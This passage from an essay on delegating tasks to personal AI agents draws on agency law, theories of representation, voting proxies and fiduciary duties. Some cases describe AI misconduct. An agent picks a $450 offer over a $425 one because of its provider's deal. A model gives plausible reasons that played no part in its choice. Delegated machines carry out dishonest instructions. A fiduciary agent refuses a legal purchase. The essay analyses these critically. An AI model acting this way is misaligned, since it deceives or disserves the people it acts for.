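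Neither defence would have succeeded even with a better estimate of the owner's wishes. The tomatoes' owner might well have agreed to sell them, but the railway still had to ask. When agency of necessity does apply, the agent's authority comes from a legal rule that covers property in danger when the owner can't be reached. A prediction of the owner's wishes can then help the agent choose how to protect the property.

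By these standards, the traveller's agent couldn't buy the Lisbon fare that expires while she is on a plane, because she would lose only a bargain. She would stand to lose more if an airline cancelled her flight home while she was in the air and the last seats on the next one were selling.

Even then, the agent might not need the doctrine of necessity, since she had asked it to get her there and back. The second Restatement, from 1958, also tied an agent's emergency authority to the task the principal had entrusted to it. If something unforeseen happened and the agent couldn't practicably contact the principal, it had authority to do what it reasonably believed necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in its charge. A rescuer who relies on necessity, by contrast, may never have dealt with the person they help.

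### Forms of mandate for software

A person can limit a human agent in a sentence and trust him to understand it. Software needs limits that another system can check. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe six forms that delegation to an AI agent can take. For the holiday traveller, they might look like this:

| Form of mandate | What the traveller might say |
|---|---|
| Full | "Do anything that I could do." |
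| Scoped | "Book flights and hotels, but stay out of my savings account." |
| Conditional | "Book it once my employer has approved my leave." |
| Time-limited | "You have until Friday." |
| Limited in onward delegation | "You can use a hotel-booking agent, but it can't bring in another." |
| Joint | "Book only if my husband agrees too." |

Ibrahim and Li compare full delegation to impersonation and argue that agents should have their own identities rather than pass as their users. The other forms of delegation can be combined, so the traveller could let her agent book only hotels and only until Friday.

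Many systems give an app a digital token whose permissions are fixed when it is issued. Ibrahim and Li propose checking the current state of the delegation each time the agent tries to act. In their example, an employee named Bob lets an agent act for him for an hour, after which it loses access. During that hour, the agent can open a folder only if Bob may open it himself, his delegation is still valid, and the agent is working in the part of the company that the folder belongs to.

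This design mainly controls what an agent can reach, because Ibrahim and Li think it impractical to list everything an agent might do. That works well for folders but less well for a payment card, which can buy a refundable ticket, a nonrefundable one or the driver's gaming system. Similarly, Blycha and colleagues point out that a technical protocol can establish that a system gave an agent permission, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority.

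Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so, and it is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If the traveller's agent hands the hotel search to another company's agent, a system can count the steps in the chain, but it is much harder to say what it would mean for the traveller's agent to be responsible for the result.

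### How a mandate goes stale

Suppose the traveller tells her agent in March to book a week in August as soon as the fare drops below $400. In June she emails a friend that her mother will have surgery that week, and the next day the fare drops below $400. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to what it is about to do. An agent that has read the email should not book the trip.

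In this case a prediction does change what the agent may do, even though she has told it nothing new. The email to her friend couldn't have authorized a booking, but it can end the agent's authority to make one. This asymmetry is easy to justify if the purpose of a mandate is to leave her in charge. If the agent wrongly concludes that she has changed her mind, it can check with her, and at worst she misses a cheap fare, but if it wrongly concludes that she wants something new, it spends her money. The rule also means that the more an agent reads, the more ways it has to lose its authority. If it had seen only the fare alerts, it could reasonably have gone ahead with the booking.

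The traveller can also revoke the mandate herself under section 3.10, even if she agreed not to, with exceptions such as powers that secure a debt. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. A human agent has notice when he reads her letter. But if she types "stop booking things" into a chat window while a task she started last week is still monitoring fares in the background, it isn't obvious that the part of the system that makes purchases has notice. If that part had to check the current state of her delegation before each purchase, as Ibrahim and Li propose, recording her revocation once would stop it.

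A principal may become unable to revoke her agent's authority. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the authority ends when the agent has notice that she has died, that she has permanently lost the capacity to do the act in question, or that a court has found she lacks capacity. She can keep the authority in force after she loses capacity by signing a document that says so, usually called a durable power of attorney. But if the traveller spends a week unconscious in hospital, her agent keeps its authority even without such a document, and nobody can correct the agent during that week.

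Dementia is harder to deal with than a sudden loss of capacity because the decline is gradual, and a capable personal agent could hide it. If the agent keeps paying a user's bills, reordering her groceries and answering messages in her style, her family and her bank might see no sign that she has stopped supervising it.

### Can software be an agent in law?

Section 1.01 of the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, a term that includes companies. The commentary says a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, because both must be able to hold rights and owe duties. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, the legal consequences for its user are the same as with any other tool, even if nobody could have anticipated the malfunction.

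Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. Chopra and White argued that the law could treat software as a legal agent without making it a person. Roman law provided a precedent, since enslaved people could make contracts that bound their masters although the law denied that they were legal persons. Chopra and White also thought that treating software as an agent would distribute risk more fairly. If software is only a tool, its user may be held responsible for every strange purchase it makes, whereas if it is an agent, a court can ask whether it had the authority to make the purchase.

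Matthew Oliver took the opposite side in a 2021 article, arguing that algorithms are not agents and turning to the ordinary contract rules on offers and mistakes. Those rules can sometimes release a buyer from an absurd order without anyone having to decide what authority the software had. They are less helpful when a purchase looks normal to the shop but the buyer never authorized it.

Blycha and colleagues object to making software a legal person because courts would have no good way to enforce its obligations. They say no AI system has legal personhood so far. They also cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this submission "remarkable" and held the airline responsible. The ruling doesn't refute Chopra and White, since a principal can also be responsible for what its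 agent tells customers.

Others use agency law without taking a side on the software's status. Kolt uses it as an analytic framework, alongside the economic theory of why people who work for others don't always do what those others want. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. Agency law raises questions such as whether the agent may use any platform, when it has to report back, and whether it may pass work to other agents. Kolt doesn't assume that the law's answers for human agents will work for AI agents. Monitoring, for instance, may work badly when software makes decisions very quickly and nobody can interpret them.

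Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that applying agency law directly is not the best way to manage what is "fundamentally software". They instead use the law to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for engineering solutions. A shop's website, for example, can accept only certain kinds of request from an agent, which might stop a bad order more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit.

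This approach seems sensible for designing agents, but the traveller would still need to know whom to hold responsible if her agent exceeded its mandate. It could be the provider. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. A personal agent's provider could likewise agree to act for the traveller, take her instructions and pay for mistakes. But she would have to show that it had agreed to this, and the provider might reply that it had only rented her software.

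## Is a personal agent a representative or a tool?

A company that only rented software to the traveller would owe her roughly what a car-hire firm owes a driver, which is a product that works. A representative would owe her more, such as following her instructions and explaining what they had done. Knowing what representation involves helps to decide which comparison fits a personal agent better. Political theorists have long studied representation because politicians make decisions for many people they have never met.

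### Four views of representation

Discussions of representation usually start with Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin held that to represent people is to "make present again" those who are absent, and she distinguished four views of what this involves.

The formal view of representation concerns how someone becomes a representative and how the people they represent can hold them to account. Elections put a member of parliament in office and later let voters remove her. The formal view provides no standard for judging how well she behaves in between.

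The traveller authorizes her agent when she tells it to book a holiday, and she can dismiss it by revoking its access. But the threat of dismissal influences politicians partly because they want to keep their seats. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, so the threat affects only its provider, which wants to keep her subscription.

Accountability can also mean that representatives explain what they did and why, an older sense of the word that the political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes from sanctions. They may publish their reasons, as the US Supreme Court does in its opinions, or they and the people they represent may question each other. An agent can do something like this at any hour. If the traveller asks why it chose the nine-hour layover, it will produce a reason, but a language model can write a good reason for a choice whether or not that reason played any part in it.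 A record made at the time, showing her instruction and the flights the agent rejected, would be better evidence.

Descriptive representation means resembling the people represented. People who want a parliament to have the same share of women or farmers as the population are applying this standard, and it is the one a digital twin meets best. But resemblance doesn't confer authority. The traveller's identical twin sister can't sign the traveller's lease, even though she may resemble her more closely than any model does.

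Symbolic representatives stand for people as an emblem does, and are judged by how far those people accept them. The traveller might come to regard messages in her agent's style as her own. That is at least an attitude of hers, but people can accept a symbol without giving it any power to act for them, as football fans do with their club's mascot.

Substantive representation means acting for people and serving their interests, as Muse and dots did when they got the reporter cheaper tires. Theorists disagree about whether people's wishes or a more objective standard should define those interests. Either way, serving someone's interests doesn't by itself give anyone authority, just as the bystander at the unstable bridge didn't become the man's representative by protecting him.

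Pitkin thought that the four views of representation could conflict. An agent that copied the traveller faithfully would buy her another nonrefundable ticket, while one that served her interests would hesitate. Only authorization directly concerns what the agent is entitled to do. Likeness gives the agent the weakest claim to act for her, because a model can resemble her without her agreement or any benefit to her.

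### What the word "twin" suggests

In engineering, a "digital twin" is a computer model that sensors keep up to date with a physical system, such as a turbine. In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue that the term misleads people when companies and researchers use it for language models of individuals. They consider three standards that such a model might have to meet to count as a twin. The weakest requires only that people who know the person can't tell the model's answers from hers. A stricter one also requires the model to draw on the facts and memories that shaped her and to act consistently at work, at home and with friends. The strictest requires conscious experience like hers. They conclude that current systems meet none of these standards.

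Their evidence about answers comes mainly from one 2024 experiment. Researchers asked the philosopher Daniel Dennett and a model fine-tuned on his writings the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each question from the model. Experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell which answers were his. The experiment is weak evidence about newer models and people whose writing is less distinctive.

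Annoni and colleagues also object that people change while a trained model stays fixed, so the model has to copy one version of the person. An agent that reads this morning's email partly avoids this problem. But someone still has to decide whether the agent should copy the traveller who took nine cheap flights or the same traveller after resolving to fly less.

The researchers' most useful point for delegation is about the word "same". Two children can have the same bicycle, meaning two bicycles that are alike, or the same mother, meaning one woman. A digital twin is the same as the traveller only in the first sense. Even a flawless twin would be separate from her and would need her permission to act for her. The name makes this easy to forget because it suggests that the twin is the traveller, and nobody needs permission from herself. "Role-playing system", one alternative the researchers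 discuss, would make the mistake less tempting, because playing a king doesn't give an actor the authority to sign a treaty.

### Proxies in group decisions

Some researchers call models of individuals "representatives". *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines digital representation as simulating a person's behaviour so that a group's decision procedure produces an equivalent outcome.

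They begin with a digital clone, which would give every possible response with the same probability as the person. This standard is stricter than necessary, because differences in wording often don't affect the decision. Matching single responses can also be too weak a test, because small errors may grow over several rounds of discussion. So they compare the results of the whole process:

gap = max L(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)])

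ω is the decision the group reaches when everyone takes part in person, and ω′ is the decision it reaches when models replace some or all of the participants. Q scores a decision by how good it is for each participant, E averages over chance, and L measures the difference between the two sets of scores. The maximum is the largest difference across all the decision procedures and ways of scoring under consideration, and a smaller maximum means better representation.

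This definition can give strange results when it covers only one procedure. Suppose three friends always choose a restaurant by majority vote, and two of them always vote for Thai food. A model that voted at random on the third friend's behalf would have a gap of zero, because they would eat Thai food however it voted. But he might still want the others to know that he had voted for pizza.

Jarrett and colleagues tested their approach on data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might accept, each person criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers simulated only the criticism. They fine-tuned models on data from 1,828 participants, then had the models criticize drafts on behalf of the other 462, based on the opinions those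 people had written. For example, one participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people away. The larger of two fine-tuned models raised the same worry, while the smaller one only praised the draft.

When fine-tuned models replaced one person or a whole group, the replaced people's predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. Models without fine-tuning did worse. But when another language model compared the final statements, replacing a single person made little difference, even if the replacement was weak. The researchers think this is probably because the mediator disregarded unusual criticisms. By this measure, even a weak model can adequately represent someone the mediator ignores.

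A model also predicted the agreement, so nobody asked the participants whether they accepted the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the firmest basis for calling something a representative. They intend their models for simulation, such as testing a decision procedure before people use it, not as substitutes for human accountability. The definition suits that purpose because a simulation commits nobody. But the definition leaves out how anyone becomes a representative, so a model the traveller had appointed would get the same score as an identical copy a thief had stolen.

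Outcomes can also match when every proxy misstates its user's views. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use game theory to study two people who each choose how much to tell their own proxy. In their example, Alice likes quiet weekends and Bob likes sociable ones. Each proxy starts with a guess about people in general and moves towards its user's real preference as the user reveals more:

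expressed preference = w × true preference + (1 − w) × general guess

The weight w rises from 0, when the user reveals nothing, to 1, when the user reveals everything. The joint decision is the average of what the two proxies express.

Suppose the general guess is 0, Alice's preference is 3 and Bob's is −3, and each has revealed enough for their proxy to give that preference a weight of one half. The proxies express 1.5 and −1.5, which average to 0, just as 3 and −3 would. If Bob's preference were 2 instead, the proxies would express 1.5 and 1, giving a decision of 1.25, although Alice and Bob would have settled on 2.5 in person. Each proxy understates its user's preference by half in both cases, but the errors cancel only in the first, because the preferences there are opposed.

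In this model, nobody tells their proxy everything, because Chen and colleagues assume that doing so carries an infinite penalty. People with similar preferences tend to reveal less and rely on each other's proxies, while people who disagree reveal more to stop the decision moving away from them. Judged by preferences alone, the pair together never do better through proxies than in person, although one of them may. Proxies can still be worthwhile if taking part in person would take enough time and effort. The game lets people stay silent but not lie, so it doesn't cover someone who exaggerates to move the average closer to what she wants.

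A proxy may be inaccurate partly because its user chose to withhold information. If Alice would rather not explain why she wants a quiet weekend, an agent that inferred the reason from her emails might express her preference better, but it would override her decision to keep that reason private.

### AI proxies for real votes

Proposals to let AI cast real votes usually start from low turnout. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, cites a vote on renovating one of Madrid's main squares in which only 8% of eligible people took part. He imagines a society in which every voter has a "voting avatar" that debates and votes for them. Sylvia, the main character in his story, receives the day's political agenda each morning and usually ignores it. Her avatar has learned her views from her emails, social media conversations and the votes she still casts herself. One night she discovers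 that it suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from Mars because she had read dubious sources out of curiosity. She corrects it in a five-minute discussion that also helps her form her own view.

If Sylvia hadn't looked, her avatar could have cast a vote based on her idle reading. The avatar's predictions can become votes because of a social rule, under which a central voting authority recognizes it as her proxy, not because it knows her well. Grandi leaves the legal status of such decisions open and warns that data about voters' views could make vote buying easier.

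Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose a more practical version. Mutual funds hold shares for large numbers of small investors, and fund managers vote those shares while knowing little about what each investor wants. When the fund company Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible signed up. Under the proposal, each investor would have an AI representative trained on her stated preferences, which would estimate the probability (p) that she supports a given measure. The fund would weight each estimate by her share of the fund (v):

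estimated support = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

Suppose three investors own 45%, 30% and 25% of a fund, and their AI representatives estimate each investor's chance of supporting a measure at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Weighted by ownership, estimated support is 62.5%, so a fund that follows the majority votes yes. But Fulay and colleagues would also allow the fund to round each estimate to a yes or a no first. Then only the largest investor counts as a supporter, support is 45%, and the fund votes no. The predictions are the same in both cases, so making them more accurate wouldn't settle how the fund should vote, and someone with authority has to choose the rule.

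Fulay and colleagues also suggest that AI representatives might eventually vote as investors would if they had more time and knowledge. An investor would find such a vote hard to challenge, because the fund could always reply that she would have agreed if she had studied the matter. The researchers suggest showing people these better-informed conclusions to consider for themselves. They would also have the AI explain its votes and let investors correct it.

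The proposal compares better with current practice than with an investor casting her own vote. Currently, a manager who knows nothing about her views votes her shares, so a rough estimate of those views might be an improvement if she has agreed to its use. Nobody has yet tested the proposal with real investors.

### Who would answer for the agent?

The argument that a personal agent is only a tool rests on what human representatives can do and software can't. A lawyer agrees to take a case, owes her client care and honesty, and can lose her licence if she mishandles it. Software doesn't agree to anything in this sense, owes nobody anything and has no licence to lose. If it apologizes for booking the wrong week, it loses nothing by doing so. Calling it a representative may also let companies blame software that can't pay damages, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

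But the tool view doesn't explain complaints about discretion very well. When a drill breaks, it has failed to do what its maker said it would. The agent that chose the nine-hour layover followed the traveller's instruction without malfunctioning, but she complains that a decent assistant would have taken more care with her time. Other people also rely on what an agent tells them. The two parents who answered Muse's messages about the nanny could reasonably have treated those messages as coming from the family.

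An engineer could treat a standard of conduct such as a spending cap as a design requirement, like a car's need for brakes. It is harder to treat a duty to read the traveller's instructions as she would reasonably mean them that way, because the duty makes sense only if something is acting for her. Mateescu makes a related argument in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*. Existing frameworks for trustworthy AI mainly evaluate properties of the system, such as its reliability, but a reliable system can still act for someone who never properly delegated the task to it.

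A middle position judges the agent by the standards of a representative but places the duties on its provider. If a law firm's software misses a court deadline, the client blames the firm, whether or not the software promised anything. An agent's provider can likewise accept the role, keep records, pay compensation and fix the product, which covers most of what software lacks according to the tool view.

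This position has difficulties too. A provider may insist that it only sells subscriptions and does not take on clients as a law firm does. A person who runs free software on her own computer may have no provider to hold responsible. It would also be unfair to make a provider answer for every fraud that a user deliberately requests.

Mansbridge points out that representatives need less supervision if they already have their own reasons to do what the people they represent want. A friend who books the traveller's holiday hopes she will enjoy it, but a provider may only need her to be satisfied enough to renew her subscription, so enforceable duties are more important for a provider. On the middle position, which seems the best of the three, the traveller's representative is the provider acting through its software, as long as she has authorized the provider and it has accepted the role.

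### Delegation and dishonesty

If providers took on these duties, users might feel less responsible for what their agents did. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft paper, reviews evidence that delegation to machines can already encourage dishonesty. In 2021, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan argued that AI is more dangerous to people's ethics as a delegate than as a role model, adviser or partner. Delegation lets people avoid knowing exactly what happens, distances them from anyone harmed, and can change how responsible they feel.

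In experiments that Köbis and colleagues published in 2025, people were more willing to use a machine to get dishonest results when they could give it a broad goal or train it on examples. The machines carried out fully unethical instructions more often than human delegates did, and safeguards only partly prevented this.

People often give personal agents broad goals. Someone selling a car that has been in an accident might tell an agent to get the highest price and then avoid reading the advertisement closely, even though they might never write "hide the accident". A human assistant might refuse to leave out the accident, or at least ask about it. To show who was responsible, a record would need to include both the seller's goal and the agent's steps.

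Common remedies are to disclose what an agent is doing and let its user override it. The draft accepts these as necessary but argues they are incomplete for highly personalized agents. Delegation usually seems dangerous because it makes people feel detached from an act, but a personalized agent might make its acts feel like the user's own, a state the draft calls Proxy Agency. In its main example, an investor's trading agent, trained on three years of her transactions, starts exploiting less-informed traders. She may be able to see and stop the trades, but they look like her own competent strategy, so she doesn't sense that anything needs stopping.

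The draft predicts, without offering data, that users of personalized agents will feel most like the author of an act, and examine it least, when the agent proposes it and they choose or approve it. Duet and OpenAI's payment feature use this kind of approval. If the prediction is right, current products rely on users' judgment when users are least likely to notice that they are harming someone else.

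People may also approve requests carelessly because they are tired of them. An experiment could help separate the two explanations by giving some people a personalized agent and others a generic one that asks for approval just as often. Tiredness should affect both groups about equally, while the draft predicts that people with the personalized agent will feel a stronger sense of authorship and scrutinize less.

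### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

Mateescu proposes that delegation to an AI agent is legitimate only if it meets five conditions: authorization, bounded scope, intelligible oversight, contestability, and the preservation of people's practical capacities.

Users must be able to decide what they delegate and later change or withdraw their permission. Merely using a product or accepting its general terms doesn't count as authorization. An agent that booked the Lisbon trip because of a confident prediction would not meet this standard. Neither would Sylvia's avatar, unless she had chosen to let it vote for her. The standard may be stricter than the law of agency, which can treat the traveller's silence as permission if she has noticed repeated flight changes.

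The agent's scope also needs clear limits, such as a maximum price, a list of permitted tasks or situations in which it must ask again. Mateescu aims to keep an agent's authority in proportion to what its user understands. A $3,000 budget limits what the traveller can lose, but it doesn't achieve this aim if she doesn't know the agent may give up her right to a refund.

For oversight to be intelligible, users must be able to find out what the agent did, under what authority and for what purpose, but they don't need to understand how the model works. If a record shows that the agent booked a hotel because the traveller asked for one near her conference, she can compare the booking with her instruction. A record containing only a prediction that she would have chosen the hotel may be correct, but it doesn't show what authority the agent had to book it.

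Users must also be able to interrupt an agent, revise what it is doing and refuse the result. If an agent is about to buy a nonrefundable ticket, for example, the traveller needs a chance to object before the purchase, because cancelling afterwards won't help her much unless someone else pays to reverse it. The trading example suggests that she also needs to know enough about the effects on other people to see why she might object.

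The condition about practical capacities is the hardest to defend. Mateescu worries that people who delegate constantly will lose the understanding they need to supervise their agents. But an accountant still has authority to prepare a client's tax return even if the client, after 30 years of using an accountant, can no longer prepare it herself. An agent may also let a disabled person do things that she could not do alone. It would be more plausible to require only that users keep enough understanding to set limits, recognize serious mistakes and dismiss the agent.

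None of the five conditions requires the agent to put its user's interests ahead of its provider's. Even if the traveller could authorize the agent, limit its spending, read its records and overrule its choices, the agent could still favour hotels that pay its provider a commission, as long as it told her so.

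## Should the agent follow the person's wishes or their interests?

An agent that picks hotels to earn a commission is working for its provider. But even an agent that worked only for the traveller would sometimes have to choose between what she wants and what is good for her. For example, she might ask for another cheap ticket that she probably won't be able to use.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long disagreed about the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes delegates, who follow the expressed preferences of the people they represent, from trustees, who follow their own understanding of the best thing to do. Edmund Burke made the best-known case for trustees in 1774, when he told the Bristol voters who had just elected him that Parliament deliberated for the whole nation and was not "a congress of ambassadors" from rival interests. He argued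 that a member therefore had to use his own judgment, even against his constituents' wishes. Burke also thought it made no sense for voters to settle a question before the debate, perhaps 300 miles from the people who would hear the arguments.

Many positions lie between the two. A representative might use discretion on routine matters but consult people before doing anything new. Or he might do whatever he thinks they would want until they tell him otherwise, which is roughly how a predictive agent works. But a politician who acts on guesses about voters' wishes gets his authority to do so from an election, not from the guesses.

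Pitkin thought theorists shouldn't try to resolve this tension. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wanted representatives to stay free to act on their own understanding of people's interests, and the people to stay free to judge their representatives by their own preferences. A representative who goes against those preferences owes the people reasons. The encyclopedia objects that her account depends on people's objective interests but never adequately explains how to identify them.

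Pitkin also denied that a representative should act as the person would have acted. In her example, someone attends a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones would give up when he saw the figures and probably decide badly, but his representative has no duty to do the same. An accurate digital twin of Jones would decide badly too. If the representative shouldn't imitate Jones, it still has to choose between doing what he would want and doing what is best for him, which is the original dispute.

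In *Representation Rethought* (2009), Andrew Rehfeld argued that this dispute combines three separate questions. The first is whose good the representative aims at, the whole nation's or only that of his constituents. The second is whose judgment he relies on, his own or theirs. The third is how far he responds to the prospect of reward or punishment, such as losing the next election. Burke's trustee serves the nation, trusts his own judgment and ignores the threat of defeat, but other combinations are possible. A politician could rely entirely on her own judgment to get as much as possible for her district.

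Some of Rehfeld's questions apply to a personal agent better than others. The agent has one principal, so it doesn't have to weigh her interests against a nation's, although it must still respect the law and other people's rights. The main competing interests are the provider's, and only the provider is affected by the threat of losing her as a customer. The question about judgment applies almost unchanged, because the agent may know more about fares than the traveller does, or notice that she keeps losing money on them.

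Burke's argument from distance fails if the agent can reach the traveller by phone. A member of parliament can't put every new argument to thousands of voters who disagree with each other, but an agent can tell one person that this fare is nonrefundable, that she has lost two like it this year and that a refundable one costs $30 more. She can then decide after hearing the arguments. Pitkin's concern for the representative's freedom also matters less here, because a politician may have a conscience to protect, whereas a booking agent's independent judgment is valuable only if it helps the traveller.

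When the agent can consult the person, it should offer its opinion about what is good for her as advice. When she has left a choice to the agent, it should use that opinion to choose well, which is why she could fairly complain about the nine-hour layover. In both cases, her interests affect how the agent should use the authority she gave it, but they don't add to that authority.

### When a person disagrees with herself

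This answer assumes that the traveller has one consistent set of wishes. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, argues that people often don't. He builds on the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1978 described self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves, which can want different things. For example, someone who is dieting in the morning may eat ice cream at midnight.

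On Schrage's view, an agent takes sides between a person's competing selves whether or not anyone meant it to. If it makes an impulsive booking at once, it has sided with the impulsive self against the one that made the plans. By default, it sides with whichever self is typing. He describes a chief financial officer who reviews 17 of an agent's recommendations after midnight and approves nearly all of them. It is unclear whether the approvals reflect his strategy or his wish to go to bed. The approval rate can't settle this, since an expert who trusts a good agent would approve just as many.

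In another of Schrage's examples, an officer tells an agent to flag any supplier renewal above a 5% threshold before accepting it. At 11pm, the same officer tells the agent to push one through anyway. Schrage doesn't think either the self who set the rule or the self at 11pm is the real one. He argues that a written charter for the agent gets its authority from the conditions in which the person wrote it. The person had reflected, made an explicit commitment at some distance from temptation, and was willing to have the results judged later.

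These conditions are good reasons to trust one decision more than another, but they are a doubtful test of authority. People sign leases when they are tired, and the leases still bind them. An agent that obeyed whichever self it thought wiser would be choosing its own principal. The officer may also know something at 11pm that he didn't know when he wrote the rule, such as that the supplier is about to cut off service. The law of agency uses a simpler test, under which a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one.

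Schrage's remedy is milder than his theory might suggest. The agent records the conflict and shows it to the officer, who can keep the rule or change it, rather than complying or refusing. For some important tasks, he would also have the agent finish the work but hold it back until the user had rethought the request, for example by correcting an assumption or tightening a constraint. This suits a renewal that can wait until morning. If the contract lapses at midnight, recording the conflict doesn't settle whether to renew it, and the agent has to follow one instruction or the other.

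People can avoid some of these conflicts by binding themselves in advance. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. The crew were right to disobey his later order because he had foreseen it and told them how to respond. Under the officer's rule, by contrast, the agent had to flag large renewals and then leave the decision to him.

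The traveller could give her agent an instruction like Odysseus's: "After midnight, don't let me book flights, whatever I say." That would give the agent some authority to refuse her at one in the morning. But the agent may not know whether she wants a flight on impulse or because her father is ill, whereas Odysseus's crew knew when the ship had passed the Sirens. She can also revoke the agent's authority, even if she promised not to. A delay would respect both her earlier instruction and her new one better than a flat refusal. Except in an emergency, the agent could wait until eight in the morning and book the flight if she still wanted it.

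If an agent infers that a person wants to be restrained, that only justifies asking her whether she wants such a rule, at a time when she isn't tempted to break it. For example, the agent might correctly infer from her emails and her complaints about lost fares that she would like someone to stop her from buying nonrefundable tickets. But if it then refused to buy one without having asked her, it would be enforcing a promise she had never made to herself.

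### The duty of loyalty

An agent that acts on the traveller's impulses is at least serving her. The law requires this much of human agents through the duty of loyalty, under which everything an agent does in that role must be for the principal's benefit. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) shows what the duty adds to following instructions with the example of a person who sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills her $10,000 and keeps the difference. She has her widgets at the price she expected to pay, but the agent has still wronged her, because she was entitled to the lower price it found.

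Software can't keep money, so when an agent is disloyal, the company behind it benefits. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and chooses the $450 offer because its company has a deal with that seller. The purchase satisfies her instruction, but she is $25 worse off and may never find out, because only the agent saw the lower price. A human agent who did this would have violated the duty of loyalty.

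A good model of the user would make this sort of disloyalty easier to hide. If the agent can predict that she will accept $450 when she sees no other offer, its provider can work out how much to take without provoking a complaint. Her satisfaction would confirm the prediction without showing that the agent had served her.

Riedl and Desai argue that loyalty is therefore not the same as alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Companies that develop large language models mostly aim for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The agent that paid $450 was helpful because it got the user what she asked for. It might have told her nothing false, and it produced none of the harmful output that safety training usually targets, such as defamation or bomb-making instructions. Riedl and Desai want developers of shopping agents to build loyalty and disclosure into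 their standards of honesty and harmlessness.

Disclosure only works if it gives the user information they can act on. A person can knowingly accept a conflict of interest, as some house buyers do when they use an agent who also works for the seller. The shopper could read about possible commissions in the terms of service and still not know that a $425 offer existed. She would need to see both prices and learn about the commission before she paid.

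### Advocates and fiduciaries

This conflict may become normal unless people make a deliberate effort to prevent it. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes representatives, who act for one side, from go-betweens, who move back and forth between the sides as a matchmaker does. It describes today's digital platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and control how the two sides can deal with each other. An agent built by such a company, which the paper calls a platform agent, would have the same incentives and would know each user intimately. It could favour the company's own products or those of its advertisers. Users who had stopped searching for themselves would be less likely to notice, and switching to another agent would mean losing years of knowledge about their tastes.

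Kapoor and colleagues expected platform companies to produce the first successful agents because they already had the users, the data and large investments to recoup. Meta's Muse has spread rapidly, which fits that forecast, but its popularity doesn't show that it favours Meta's advertisers.

Their alternative is an agent advocate, which would act only for its user and could run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. If buyers and sellers each had one, they could deal with each other more directly, though they would still need a service to bring them together. The researchers call for broad public access to computing power and capable models that platforms don't own. They also want open standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

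In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that conversational agents designed to seem like attentive advisers should have fiduciary duties, as doctors and lawyers do, and that these duties could formally fall on the companies that design and deploy the agents. The agent would have to act in good faith for the user's best interests and protect her private information. If it had a conflict of interest, it would have to disclose it, remove it or decline to advise. For example, if payday lenders had funded the platform, the agent would have to disclose this to a user who asked about small-business loans.

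Erickson argues that an agent with a fiduciary duty to serve people's best interests should be an adviser, not a moral authority. Critics could object that such an agent would end up running people's lives. If a user asked for tips on the best vape, for example, a strict fiduciary might refuse because vaping is likely to harm her health. Erickson says the agent could warn her and still answer, and reserve refusal for egregious requests, such as illegal ones. In harder cases, he would consider how severe, likely and immediate the harm is, and whether it falls on other people.

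This reply is convincing about giving information but less so about taking action. A personal agent might have to buy the vape and reorder supplies every month, which involves it more deeply than answering a question. Erickson also suggests that a fiduciary agent could consider a user's health and wellbeing more holistically than it would under current safety rules, which would give it many more occasions to disapprove.

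But the objection applies mainly to the duty to serve someone's best interests. The duty of loyalty forbids an agent to profit at the user's expense, which doesn't limit her choices. A lawyer can tell a client that a settlement is foolish but has to accept it if the client insists. Similarly, an agent that warned the user once and then bought the vape at the best price would be loyal and would respect her choice. If it refused and steered her towards nicotine patches from its provider's sponsor, it would be both paternalistic and disloyal.

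### When agents bargain for people

A loyal agent can still be a poor negotiator. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. One model acted for a buyer who wanted the lowest possible price within a budget. The other acted for the seller and knew the wholesale cost. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, played both roles against each other for up to 30 rounds. The negotiations covered 50 products, each with five buyer budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

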